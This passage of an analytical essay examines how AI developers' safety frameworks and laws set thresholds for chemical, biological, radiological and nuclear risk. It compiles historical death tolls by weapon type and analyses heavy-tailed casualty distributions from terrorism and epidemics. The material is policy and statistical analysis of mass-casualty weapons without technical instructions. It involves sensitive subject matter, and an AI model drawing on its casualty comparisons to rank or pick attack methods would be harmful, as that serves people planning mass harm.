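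| Google DeepMind, third version, 2025 | CBRN | "Severe", with no figure | Threshold depends on added expected harm |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN | No figure | A listed type or another serious risk |
| California, SB 53 | CBRN | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Both a listed danger and the minimum harm |

### Nuclear weapons and the reasons for leaving them out

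In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear weapons out of its tracked categories but kept chemical weapons in, although nuclear weapons would come near the top of any list ordered by size of harm. OpenAI's reasons were that building a working nuclear weapon takes substantial classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. It also argues that, because of legal controls, nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

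Not tracking nuclear weapons is consistent with the five criteria, because a risk must meet all of them and a very severe one can still fail another. OpenAI does not say which criterion nuclear weapons failed. Secrecy suggests "measurable", while the barriers suggest "plausible" or "net new". The barriers affect how likely an attack is, whereas secrecy only limits who can run the tests. If the US government gave OpenAI's testers the right clearances, they could measure a model's ability in this area, and nuclear weapons might qualify for tracking without having become any more dangerous.

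The argument from physical barriers also cannot settle the matter without numbers. In an invented example, a nuclear attacker has a 0.5 chance of planning well, a 0.0001 chance of getting the fissile material and a 0.1 chance of building and delivering the weapon. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.0001 × 0.1, or 5 in a million. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise it to 10 in a million. If the weapon killed 100,000 people, the extra 5 in a million would add 0.5 expected deaths per attempt. That is five times the 0.1 that perfect planning added in the earlier four-stage example, where a successful attack killed 100 people. Nuclear attempts are presumably much rarer, and making the fissile material ten times harder to get would reverse the order, so OpenAI may be right, but its reasons are not enough to establish that.

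The same reasons apply poorly to radiological weapons, although OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks together. A dirty bomb needs neither a secret design nor fissile material. Gupta and colleagues, working for a private company, could test a model on radiological planning with recruited experts. OpenAI calls radiological risks related to nuclear ones but distinct, and plans to use its nuclear research to inform its work on them.

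The size of the harm would have been a better reason for OpenAI to leave out radiological weapons. Under its 2025 definition, a large dirty bomb may not count as severe, because the $30 billion of damage in the Sandia studies falls well short of hundreds of billions and the 1,500 deaths from evacuation are barely "thousands". OpenAI mentions severity only to explain why it will research nuclear risks before radiological ones. Under California's law the same bomb would probably count, provided the statute covers deaths in the evacuation or treats enough of the $30 billion as property damage.

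OpenAI therefore uses the size of the harm to put biological tests ahead of chemical ones and nuclear research ahead of radiological research, and to exclude persuasion. It uses feasibility to compare nuclear with chemical weapons. OpenAI can defend each of these decisions, but it cannot accurately present the result as a ranking by harm. The word "research" in the category's name does not imply that the danger is smaller. OpenAI trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building nuclear and radiological weapons, and it tests those refusals, but it has no threshold for these weapons that would require stronger safeguards once a model's ability reached it.

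### "CDC Class A" and contagion

The other inconsistency is within the biological category. At the Critical level, OpenAI's example of a highly dangerous new threat is one comparable to a new "CDC Class A biological agent". OpenAI explains the comparison as "high mortality, ease of transmission". The example first appeared in 2023 and remains in the 2025 version. Tier 3 of the governance framework also uses it.

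The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, calls this group Category A, which it drew up to prepare for bioterrorism. The category contains anthrax, botulism, plague, smallpox, tularemia and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. Smallpox, pneumonic plague and some of the fevers spread between people, but anthrax, botulism and tularemia normally do not. Under the CDC's criteria, an agent can qualify if an attacker could easily disseminate it, even if patients do not infect one another. OpenAI's explanation includes the criterion about transmission but omits the one about dissemination.

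The difference could lead two evaluators who both follow OpenAI's text to rate the same model differently. Suppose a model enabled an expert to design a new toxin as deadly as the one that causes botulism. An evaluator who used the CDC's list would rate the model Critical, and under the 2025 text OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An evaluator who used the explanation might rate it only High, because the toxin does not spread between people.

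A contagious but less lethal virus raises the opposite problem. The virus behind COVID-19 is not in Category A, and it does not clearly fit "high mortality" because it killed only a small share of the people it infected. It still killed millions because it infected so many. A new virus of the same kind would by definition meet the size test in Anthropic's version 3.4, while OpenAI's evaluators would have to decide whether total deaths or deaths per infection mattered more.

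OpenAI can reply that the CDC agents are only an example, and that a sensible evaluator would read the example together with the explanation. Its staff probably read it that way. The wording could still be fixed easily by replacing the label with a description of the effect, such as an agent that spreads between people and could kill millions. New toxins would then need their own threshold, set at the number of people a single release could reach.

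The repair would not change the other criterion for Critical, which a model meets by completing all the engineering of a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention. US rules on dangerous biological agents also cover ricin, a poison that harms only the people who receive it, so a model that could make ricin would get the same rating as one that could make smallpox. OpenAI may intend this, since full automation could allow many attacks at once. If so, one criterion for Critical depends on the size of the harm and the other on autonomy, and the rating alone would not show which one a model had met.

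## How much harm each weapon type has done and could do

Weapon type predicts the size of the harm fairly well for radiological weapons, since past accidents and official studies point to few deaths. It predicts harm poorly for biological weapons, which include both the anthrax letters that killed five people and the kinds of viruses that have killed millions.

The figures below are deaths from a single event unless noted otherwise. Attackers have rarely used these weapons, so some figures come from accidents and natural outbreaks instead.

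### Chemical weapons

Poison gas killed about 90,000 people and injured more than a million in the First World War, by the usual estimate. It was much less deadly than shells and bullets. Enemark reports that only 2 to 3 percent of the soldiers gassed on the Western Front died, that armies used more than a ton of gas for each death, and that gas caused less than 1 percent of battle deaths. Gas caused 27 percent of American casualties, but only 2 percent of the Americans gassed died, according to figures cited by the Office of Technology Assessment. Russian troops, who often lacked good masks, died at higher rates. The casualty totals cover several years of war, so they are a poor guide to what one attack can do.

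Three later attacks on civilians are more informative. In 1988 Iraqi forces attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical and conventional munitions and killed up to 5,000 people. Because they used both, nobody knows exactly how many people the chemicals killed. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. More than 5,000 others went to hospital, many of them with no sign of poisoning. In 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, killed 1,429 people by the US government's count, while French intelligence confirmed at least 281 deaths. By the US count, sarin killed about 110 times as many people in Ghouta as in Tokyo.

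The worst release of a toxic chemical on a city was an industrial accident in 1984, when a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas over the surrounding neighbourhoods at night. The state government put the deaths at 3,787, while other estimates that include later deaths reach 15,000 or more. The authorities recorded over 500,000 injuries. The accident shows what a large release can do to sleeping, unprotected people, but not how easily someone could cause one deliberately.

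US officials also estimated the harm chemical attacks might do, in disaster scenarios they wrote for emergency planners in the 2000s. Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016) reproduces the scenarios from a 2005 report to Congress. Estimated deaths in the four chemical scenarios range from 150 to 17,500. The highest figure is for an attack on a chlorine tank, which would also put 100,000 people in hospital.

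The ranking of the chemical scenarios depends on whether one counts deaths or casualties. An attack with blister agents on a crowded football stadium would kill 150 people and send 70,000 to hospital. A nerve-agent attack on three buildings would kill 6,000 and injure 350. The nerve-agent attack would cause 40 times as many deaths, but the blister-agent attack would cause 11 times as many casualties. A threshold of 1,000 deaths would include only the nerve-agent attack, and a threshold of 10,000 casualties would include only the blister-agent attack.

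### Biological weapons

The few known biological attacks have been small. The 1984 salmonella attack on salad bars in Oregon made 751 people ill but killed nobody. The 2001 anthrax letters gave 11 people the inhaled form of the disease, and five of them died, according to *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a review of evidence on laboratory safety. Others caught the milder skin form.

The best evidence on a larger release comes from Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city where anthrax escaped from a military plant in 1979. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, give the official count as 96 cases and 66 deaths. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* reports 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths. Witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths, and one article claimed as many as a thousand. The true number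 may never be known, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Most of those infected lived or worked within 4 kilometres of the plant. Anthrax is not contagious, so the outbreak did not spread beyond the people exposed to the release.

A biological agent that can spread between people will not necessarily start a large epidemic. During the Second World War, Japan's army attacked at least 11 Chinese cities with plague and killed an estimated 700 civilians, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The weapons were unreliable, had little military effect, and caused thousands of unintended casualties among Japan's own troops.

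Natural pandemics show how much harm a contagious agent can do when it spreads. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 50 million people by a common estimate, though other estimates range from 17 million to 100 million. Countries have reported about 7 million deaths from COVID-19, and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021 alone. An attack could be less or more deadly than these pandemics, because attackers might release something less transmissible or choose an agent because few people were immune to it.

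Laboratory accidents offer some evidence between small attacks and natural pandemics. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported leaks since 1901, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. They examined seven well-studied incidents in detail, and the effects varied enormously:

- In 1955 an American company sold polio vaccine that contained live virus. The incident paralysed 164 people and killed 10. Some recipients infected their families, but the virus spread little in the wider community.
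- In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared from circulation turned up in northeast China and then spread worldwide. It closely resembled viruses from around 1950, which suggests that a laboratory had stored it. Most of the illness was mild, and estimates of deaths vary widely.
- In 1995 Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease that mosquitoes carry, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. Many investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped from a laboratory.

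The 1977 outbreak is the most relevant to the dispute over pandemic-class weapons. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that the virus was released by accident, and the accidental-release explanation became widely accepted only around 2009. If it is right, a virus from a laboratory has already spread around the world without an attacker. However, many older people were immune to that strain, so the outbreak was much less deadly than one caused by a new virus could be.

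The Venezuelan outbreak kept growing long after any release, but it doesn't fit neatly into a contagious group because the disease spread mainly through mosquitoes. For evaluators who care about size of harm, whether an outbreak can keep growing matters more than whether patients infect one another directly.

The US planning scenarios for biological attacks mostly have modest casualty estimates. They give 300 deaths for anthrax in food, 2,500 deaths for pneumonic plague in a large city, and 13,000 deaths and injuries combined for anthrax released over a city. The scenario for an attack on livestock has no casualties. The scenario for a natural influenza pandemic has 87,000 deaths, far fewer than the more than one million Americans who died of COVID-19. The viruses differ, but the comparison suggests that official estimates for contagious agents can be much too low as well as too high.

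### Radiological weapons

No one is known to have detonated a dirty bomb in an attack, so the best evidence is an accident in Goiânia, Brazil. In 1987 two people took a radioactive source from an abandoned clinic, hoping to sell it as scrap. The capsule broke open, and over several days people handled the glowing powder and passed pieces to friends and relatives. Twenty people went to hospital and four of them died, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Radiation sources*. Officials screened about 112,000 people, found contamination on or in 249, and moved 200 out of their homes.

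Other radiation accidents have also killed few people directly. The IAEA lists 17 fatal accidents between 1945 and 1987, which killed 59 people. Almost half of those deaths came from the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. The list leaves out people exposed beyond the site.

Official studies of dirty bombs also point to limited harm. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a draft comparison of threats to the United States, estimates that most radiological devices would affect an area ranging from less than a city block to several square miles. The US planning scenario, in which terrorists set off dirty bombs in three cities, involves 180 deaths. Brookings does not make clear whether that is the toll for each city, but the total would be 540 at most.

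The highest estimate is the 1,500 evacuation deaths in the two Sandia studies. That number depends on how many people officials decide to move, and the Goiânia accident suggests that officials may be cautious. The IAEA called the radiation limits that officials there used for evacuation and other emergency measures "extremely restrictive" and blamed political and social pressures. If officials evacuated fewer people after a dirty bomb, fewer would die from the evacuation, but some of those who stayed would receive more radiation.

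### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have the most consistent record of harm, though it is based on only two attacks, in the same week of August 1945. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki exploded with the force of 16,000 and 21,000 tons of TNT. By the end of that year, they had killed more than 110,000 people in Hiroshima and more than 70,000 in Nagasaki, according to *A Brief Description* (2014) by the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, the Japanese-American institute that studies the survivors. The cities' own estimates are about 140,000 and 74,000. Enemark gives only 68,000 for Hiroshima.

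Early counts for Nagasaki were much lower. White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Special Mission 16* (2024) cites the prefecture's count of 21,172 dead or missing at the end of August 1945 and a US Navy mission's figure of 45,000 in December. Officials did not know how many people had been in the city, because evacuees had left and forced labourers had arrived, and they began a ground survey only in mid-September. The first count was less than a third of today's estimate, even though this is one of the best-documented attacks in history. A two- or threefold difference between weapon types is therefore weak evidence that one does more harm.

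Estimates for a nuclear attack by terrorists are harder to find. The Brookings table gives no death estimate for its nuclear scenario, a 10-kiloton bomb (equal to 10,000 tons of TNT) in a large city, although it lists 450,000 or more evacuees. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Adapting Community Call Centers for Crisis Support* gives only a rough figure for the same scenario, "hundreds of thousands" of casualties.

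A terrorist's bomb could also be much smaller. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* says experts generally assume a yield between a fraction of a kiloton and 10 kilotons, compared with hundreds or thousands of kilotons for the strategic weapons that states hold. It adds that this assumption may not hold if terrorists obtain a weapon built by a state.

The table collects the record. It gives a range where the sources disagree.

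| Event | Deaths | Injured, ill or contaminated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical** | | | |
| First World War gas attacks | About 90,000 over the war | More than 1 million | Usual historical estimate |
| Bhopal, 1984 (accident) | 3,787 to 15,000 or more | More than 500,000 | State government; other estimates for the higher toll |
| Halabja, 1988 | Up to 5,000 | Perhaps 7,000 to 10,000 | Enemark for deaths; usual estimate for injuries |
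| Tokyo subway, 1995 | 13 | More than 5,000 went to hospital | Enemark for deaths; usual estimate for patients |
| Ghouta, 2013 | 281 to 1,429 | Thousands | French and US governments for deaths |
| **Biological** | | | |
| Plague attacks on Chinese cities, Second World War | About 700 civilians | Thousands of Japanese troops | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 (accident) | 66 to 68, with higher claims | 77 to 96 cases, including deaths | Dhawan and colleagues; *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* |
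| Oregon salad bars, 1984 | 0 | 751 | Enemark |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | 17 survivors | *The Biosafety Research Road Map* for deaths |
| **Natural or unknown origin** | | | |
| Influenza, from 1918 | 17 million to 100 million | Hundreds of millions | Historical estimates |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | 7 million reported; 14.9 million estimated for 2020 and 2021 | Hundreds of millions | WHO |
| **Radiological** | | | |
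| Goiânia, 1987 (accident) | 4 | 249 contaminated, including deaths | IAEA |
| **Nuclear** | | | |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | More than 110,000 | Tens of thousands | Radiation Effects Research Foundation for deaths |
| Nagasaki, 1945 | More than 70,000 | 25,000 to 112,000 | Radiation Effects Research Foundation; White Sands Missile Range Museum for injuries |

Dhawan and colleagues note that the origin of COVID-19 remains uncertain. Wherever it came from, its toll shows what such a virus can do.

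### One attack, one city, three weapons

The historical record includes wars, accidents, and attacks by armies and cults, so it cannot show what different weapons would do in the same circumstances. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment tried to compare them by considering one missile hitting a city in weather that was neither the best nor the worst for the attacker. For each weapon, it estimated the area in which unprotected people would die, then multiplied that area by a population density of 3,000 to 10,000 people per square kilometre.

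For an atomic bomb like the one used on Hiroshima, which the office put at 12.5 kilotons, the area was 7.8 square kilometres:

7.8 × 3,000 = 23,400 deaths

7.8 × 10,000 = 78,000 deaths

The office rounded these to 23,000 and 80,000. For the other missiles, it estimated 60 to 200 deaths with sarin, 30,000 to 100,000 with anthrax, and 570,000 to 1.9 million with a one-megaton hydrogen bomb, which is 80 times as powerful as the atomic bomb.

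These results are the best evidence that weapon type predicts harm. Even the lowest estimated death toll for the atomic bomb is more than 100 times the highest for sarin. But the estimates for anthrax and the atomic bomb overlap almost completely, and the comparison holds only if each attacker has one missile. The same report cites an estimate that eight bombers carrying nerve agent could kill about 125,000 unprotected civilians in a dense city under ideal conditions, which is more than the highest estimate for the atomic bomb.

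The office also estimated that an attack by a single aircraft would kill between 300 and 8,000 people with sarin and between 130,000 and 3 million with anthrax, depending on the weather and how crowded the city was. Enemark mainly objects that the office had no empirical data behind these figures. He also notes that its highest estimate for anthrax is more than 50 percent above its highest for the hydrogen bomb. The office had warned that chemical and biological weapons are much less predictable than nuclear ones.

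The anthrax estimate also counts people who receive a fatal dose as dead, although antibiotics can treat the disease if doctors recognise it in time. But doctors could not treat hundreds of thousands of patients at once as well as they treat a few. The Sverdlovsk accident does not show whether the estimate is right, because the amount of anthrax released is unknown and was probably small.

Other official estimates for anthrax are lower, and people who cite them do not always agree on the figures. According to Enemark, WHO estimated in 1970 that an attack on a city of five million would cause 250,000 casualties, including 100,000 deaths without treatment. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* reports a WHO estimate of 125,000 infections and 95,000 deaths for the same quantity of anthrax. The US planning scenario has only 13,000 deaths and injuries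 combined. The estimates do not contradict each other, because they assume different attacks, but the office's highest figure is more than 200 times the planning scenario's.

Outsiders cannot check these figures against the US government's most thorough comparison, because the Department of Homeland Security's estimates of deaths from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are secret. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* drew on the 2011 edition of the department's terrorism risk assessments. For nuclear attacks alone, the analysts considered four yields, nine cities and twelve times of the year.

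### Spread within types and gaps between them

To compare the types, one needs a low figure for nuclear weapons, and neither the two bombings nor the usual scenarios supply one. A rough figure follows from the way blast works. The distance at which a blast knocks down a house grows with the cube root of the bomb's yield, so the area grows with the two-thirds power:

A = 7.8 × (Y ÷ 12.5)^(2/3)

Here A is the lethal area in square kilometres and Y is the yield in kilotons. For a 0.1-kiloton device, the area is 7.8 × 0.04, or about 0.31 square kilometres. At the office's population densities, the blast would kill roughly 900 to 3,100 people. The rule is crude. It gives an area about a quarter smaller than the office's for the one-megaton bomb, and for very small explosions it leaves out deaths from radiation beyond the reach of the blast. The true toll would probably be higher, but it could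 still be below the 6,000 deaths in the US nerve-agent scenario.

The next table shows the lowest and highest death tolls for each weapon type. It includes attacks, accidents and official estimates, but leaves out events with no deaths and the First World War total, which covers many attacks.

| Group | Lowest toll | Highest toll | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiological | 4 (Goiânia) | 1,500 (Sandia studies, evacuation deaths) | 375 |
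| Chemical | 13 (Tokyo subway) | 125,000 (eight-bomber estimate) | About 9,600 |
| Nuclear | About 900 (0.1 kiloton, blast only) | 1.9 million (one-megaton estimate) | About 2,000 |
| Biological, all agents | 5 (anthrax letters) | 50 million (1918 influenza) | 10 million |
| Biological, not contagious | 5 (anthrax letters) | 3 million (aircraft estimate, anthrax) | 600,000 |
| Biological, contagious | 10 (polio vaccine accident) | 50 million (1918 influenza) | 5 million |

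The highest chemical toll is about 83 times the highest radiological toll, the highest nuclear toll is 15 times the highest chemical toll, and the highest biological toll is 26 times the highest nuclear toll. Each of these gaps is smaller than the spread within any of the four types, so knowing a weapon's type still leaves its toll very uncertain.

Extremes are a crude measure, because one generous estimate can stretch a range. Without the eight-bomber estimate, the highest chemical toll would be the 17,500 deaths in the chlorine scenario, which is still more than 1,300 times the toll in Tokyo. The result for biological weapons is even less sensitive to any single estimate, because recorded events alone range from five deaths to tens of millions.

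Weapon type still gives some indication of how many people a weapon could kill. A developer can be fairly confident that a dirty bomb would not kill 100,000 people, and that a nuclear explosion in a large city would kill far more than the anthrax letters did. Type therefore sets a good upper limit on deaths for radiological weapons and a good lower limit for nuclear ones, but it sets neither for biological weapons. The upper limit for chemical weapons is looser, since only an attack with military resources or a very large industrial release seems likely to kill tens of thousands.

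Whether an agent is contagious separates the biological cases much better, at least among the deadliest. The worst known release of a non-contagious agent, at Sverdlovsk, killed 68 people by the higher of the two main counts, and the 1918 influenza killed about 735,000 times as many. The bomb at Hiroshima, the worst recorded nuclear event, killed about 28,000 times as many people as the accident at Goiânia, the worst recorded radiological one. The recorded gap within the biological type is therefore larger than any between the other three types.

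If the 1993 estimates are right and a single aircraft could kill 3 million people with anthrax, the 1918 pandemic killed only about 17 times as many. A developer who accepts those estimates would have a reason to treat anthrax as seriously as a contagious virus, while one who accepts Enemark's criticism would not.

Contagion is also a poor guide to harm at the lower end of the scale. Japan's plague attacks, the 1955 polio accident and the plague scenario all involved contagious diseases, but their death tolls ranged from 10 to 2,500. Contagion doesn't help to distinguish a nerve-agent attack from a nuclear explosion either, since neither spreads from person to person. Weapon type distinguishes them better, and the bomb's yield helps too.

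Enemark points out that one night of conventional firebombing killed an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo in March 1945, by most counts more than the atomic bomb killed in Nagasaki. He uses the comparison to question why the 1993 report included chemical weapons but left out conventional ones. A chatbot could not give a terrorist a fleet of bombers, but the comparison shows that weapons outside the CBRN list can also kill on that scale.

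### How much the missing pandemic attack matters

No terrorist has ever caused a pandemic, so the highest estimates of harm from biological weapons are based on natural pandemics. This lends weight to Enemark's doubts about very large biological attacks, and Cirincione adds that prompt inoculation and quarantine could limit the number of victims. But vaccines exist only for some diseases, and a new virus could spread widely before anyone made a vaccine for it.

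The small number of contagious attacks in the past reflects states' priorities more than the harm such an attack could do. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that states planning for biological warfare usually considered agents that do not spread between people. A contagious disease might move too slowly to affect a battle, return to infect the attacker's own population, or reach neutral countries and allies. The office warned that a clandestine terrorist might not care about these problems.

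Skeptics would also need to apply their standard to the other weapon types. Nobody has dropped a megaton bomb on a city, sent eight bombers carrying nerve agent over one, or detonated a large dirty bomb. If evaluators counted only attacks that have happened, the highest tolls would be more than 110,000 for nuclear weapons, up to 5,000 for chemical, about 700 for biological and zero for radiological. That would rank biological weapons well below chemical ones on the basis of a few failed or limited attacks.

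Natural pandemics provide good evidence about how much harm one successful pandemic attack could do, but almost none about how many people would attempt one or how often they would succeed. Because starting an outbreak is difficult, a pandemic attack deserves a low probability, but a successful one could still kill far more people than the anthrax letters did.

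## What heavy-tailed casualty figures mean for the choice

People who sort by size of harm often argue that the largest events deserve the most attention because they cause most of the deaths. The largest events cause most of the deaths only if events become rarer slowly enough as they get larger. Researchers have measured how quickly terrorist attacks and epidemics become rarer with size, and the rates seem to differ.

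### Bell curves and heavy tails

People's heights follow a bell curve. Most adults are close to the average, and the chance of a particular height falls faster and faster the further it is from the average. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread. On any bell curve, about 1 value in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the average, about 1 in 32,000 is more than four above, and about 1 in a billion is more than six above.

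Death tolls behave differently. Most terrorist attacks kill few people or nobody, but a handful kill hundreds or thousands. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, and its simplest form is a power law:

P(X at least x) = (m/x)^a

Suppose death tolls of 10 or more follow a power law with a tail index of 1.4. The chance that one of these attacks kills at least 100 people is then (10/100)^1.4, or about 1 in 25. The chance is about 1 in 630 for at least 1,000 deaths and about 1 in 16,000 for at least 10,000. Each tenfold rise in the toll makes an attack about 25 times rarer, however large the toll already is. With a lower index, the chance falls more slowly as the toll rises.

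Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, illustrated the difference by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with roughly the real average. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record (2.72 metres), and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Another 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall, so the average would describe hardly anyone.

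### How much each size of event contributes

We can see which events cause the most deaths by dividing them into classes that each cover a tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 deaths and 100 to 1,000. Events in each class are 10^a times rarer than those in the class below, but kill ten times as many people on average. Each class therefore causes 10 ÷ 10^a, or 10^(1−a), times as many deaths in total as the class below it.

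The table starts from a hypothetical 1,000 deaths in the lowest class. The last column gives the share of all deaths caused by the deadliest 1 percent of events, which is 0.01^((a−1)/a) when a is above 1.

| Tail index | Deaths from events that kill 10 to 100 | From events that kill 100 to 1,000 | From events that kill 1,000 to 10,000 | Share from the deadliest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1,000 | 400 | 160 | 27% |
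| 1.1 | 1,000 | 790 | 630 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,260 | 1,580 | Depends on the largest possible event |

At a tail index of exactly 1, events in every size class cause the same total number of deaths. Above 1, each larger class accounts for fewer deaths, so smaller events make up more of the total. Below 1, each larger class accounts for more deaths, so the largest class accounts for more than any other and the total depends on how large an event can get.

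At an index of 1.1, the deadliest 1 percent of events cause two-thirds of the deaths, yet each higher class causes fewer deaths than the one below it. Both are true because the deadliest 1 percent includes all events above about 660 deaths, which span several classes.

The index also affects how reliable an average is. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) explains that when the index is below 1, a sample's average keeps growing as researchers add data. Between 1 and 2, a true average exists, but estimates of it fluctuate widely.

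### Terrorist attacks

Clauset and colleagues used a database of terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to June 2006. Each entry covers one target in one city on one day, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 count as three events. The 9,101 attacks that killed anyone caused an average of 4.35 deaths each. The deadliest, in New York, killed 2,749 people, about 7 percent of all the deaths.

Clauset and colleagues fitted a power law to the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people, choosing the exponent that made the observed tolls most probable. Their exponent of 2.38 describes the probability of an exact toll, so it is one higher than the tail index a, which is 1.38. With this index, each tenfold range of attack sizes accounts for about 0.4 times as many deaths as the range below it. The largest attacks fitted the same pattern as the smaller ones, and the researchers concluded that they were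 not outliers.

The same researchers also fitted a separate power law for each weapon type, using casualties, meaning people killed or injured. The table gives the exponents converted to a.

| Weapon | Attacks | Average casualties | Most casualties in one attack | Tail index (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 274 | 5,012 | 0.5 (0.2) |
| Fire | 133 | 17 | 1,200 | 0.9 (0.1) |
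| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 9 | 5,010 | 1.17 (0.09) |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 4 | 1,058 | 1.37 (0.05) |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 19 | 5,213 | 1.52 (0.07) |
| Knives | 254 | 2 | 107 | 1.6 (0.2) |

Taken at face value, the table supports sorting by weapon type, because it suggests that the tail depends on the weapon. At an index of 0.5, each tenfold range of attack sizes adds about 3.2 times the casualties of the range below it, so rare, large attacks would cause most chemical and biological casualties. But that estimate rests on 19 attacks. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway accounts for 96 percent of their casualties, and the other 18 average about 11 each. Clauset and colleagues also accepted that the recorded figure for Tokyo was too high. The fitted index is less sensitive to one attack than the average is, because the fit uses logarithms, but 19 cases are still very few.

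Counting deaths also changes how the risks compare, since the Tokyo attack killed only 13 people. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated the chance that, between 1968 and 2007, each kind of weapon would have caused an attack as deadly as the one on New York. They put it at 2.3 percent for chemical and biological weapons (90 percent confidence interval 0 to 8.5 percent) and 37 percent for explosives. Deaths from chemical and biological attacks had a heavy tail, but such attacks had been so rare at every size that one this deadly was still unlikely.

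For all weapons together, a simple version of the calculation uses a database of 13,274 deadly attacks, of which 994 killed at least 10 people, and a tail index of 1.4.

Chance that one of these 994 attacks kills at least 2,749: (10 ÷ 2,749)^1.4 ≈ 0.00038

Expected number of such attacks: 994 × 0.00038 ≈ 0.38

Chance of at least one: 1 − e^(−0.38) ≈ 0.32

Clauset and Woodard's full method removed the New York attack from the data, drew 10,000 random resamples of the rest, fitted a tail to each and averaged the results. With a power law, the chance was 30 or 35 percent, depending on whether they also re-estimated where the tail began. They also tried two distributions whose tails eventually thin out faster. The stretched exponential gave 19 percent, and the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, gave 11 percent. The 2007 study had rejected the log-normal, but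 Clauset and Woodard could not distinguish between the three distributions using the data.

Other data generally support a tail index above 1 for attacks in general. Clauset and Woodard also estimated the index from the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, and got 1.91, though many of the database's tolls were suspiciously round numbers. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) notes that rounding can make a power law fit worse but leave the estimated exponent accurate. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) found that deaths per attack still followed a power law within individual cities between 2002 and 2014.

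However, some groups of attacks fall close to the dividing line. Clauset and Woodard estimated a tail index of 0.93 for international attacks, in which the attacker and target came from different countries. In the 2007 study, the index for casualties was 1.02 in industrialised countries and 1.51 elsewhere. The general finding that smaller attacks matter more is therefore least secure for international attacks and attacks in industrialised countries.

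### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The average toll was 4.9 million, but the median was 76,000. Their fit to the 25 or so largest epidemics implies a tail index of about 0.62. At that index, if epidemics are grouped into tenfold size ranges, each range accounts for about 2.4 times as many deaths as the range below it.

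The concentration is visible without any fitted curve. The next table adds up Cirillo and Taleb's central estimates.

| Deaths in the epidemic | Number of epidemics | Total deaths | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 37 | 0.7 million | 0.2% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 17 | 4.5 million | 1.3% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 12 | 29 million | 8% |
| 10 million to 100 million | 5 | 180 million | 51% |
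| Over 100 million | 1 | 138 million | 39% |

Six epidemics account for 90 percent of the deaths, and the Black Death accounts for 39 percent. The second row lists COVID-19 with 133,500 deaths by April 2020, less than a hundredth of the WHO's later estimate for 2020 and 2021.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, reached a similar result with a different measure. They used records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. For each of the 182 with known durations and death tolls, they divided deaths by the epidemic's length in years and by the world population. The tail index was 0.71, which points to a very heavy tail. This figure does not convert directly into shares of deaths because they measured death rates, not total deaths.

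Marani and colleagues also found that the number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold while the distribution of their intensity stayed much the same, so how often epidemics start is partly separate from how deadly they become. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would have occurred about once in 91 years at the rate new epidemics began then, and once in 400 years at the rate of 2000 to 2019. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the interval would fall to 127 years.

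A forum post, *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, re-estimated how concentrated deaths are in the largest epidemics, after adjusting for epidemics that old records miss. It attributes 94 percent of expected epidemic deaths, measured as a share of world population, to epidemics that kill at least 0.1 percent of humanity in a year, which is now about 8 million people. The post also found that epidemic deaths have trended downward over the centuries.

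Epidemics plausibly have heavier tails than bombings because of how infection spreads. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) describes a simple model in which final tolls follow a power law with an index of 0.5 when each infected person infects exactly one other on average. Large outbreaks may stay near that point because officials and the public reduce contact as deaths mount, which lowers the average towards one. Corral calls this picture highly idealised, but it gives a reason to expect an index below 1 for contagion, and bombings have no comparable process.

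### What this implies for thresholds

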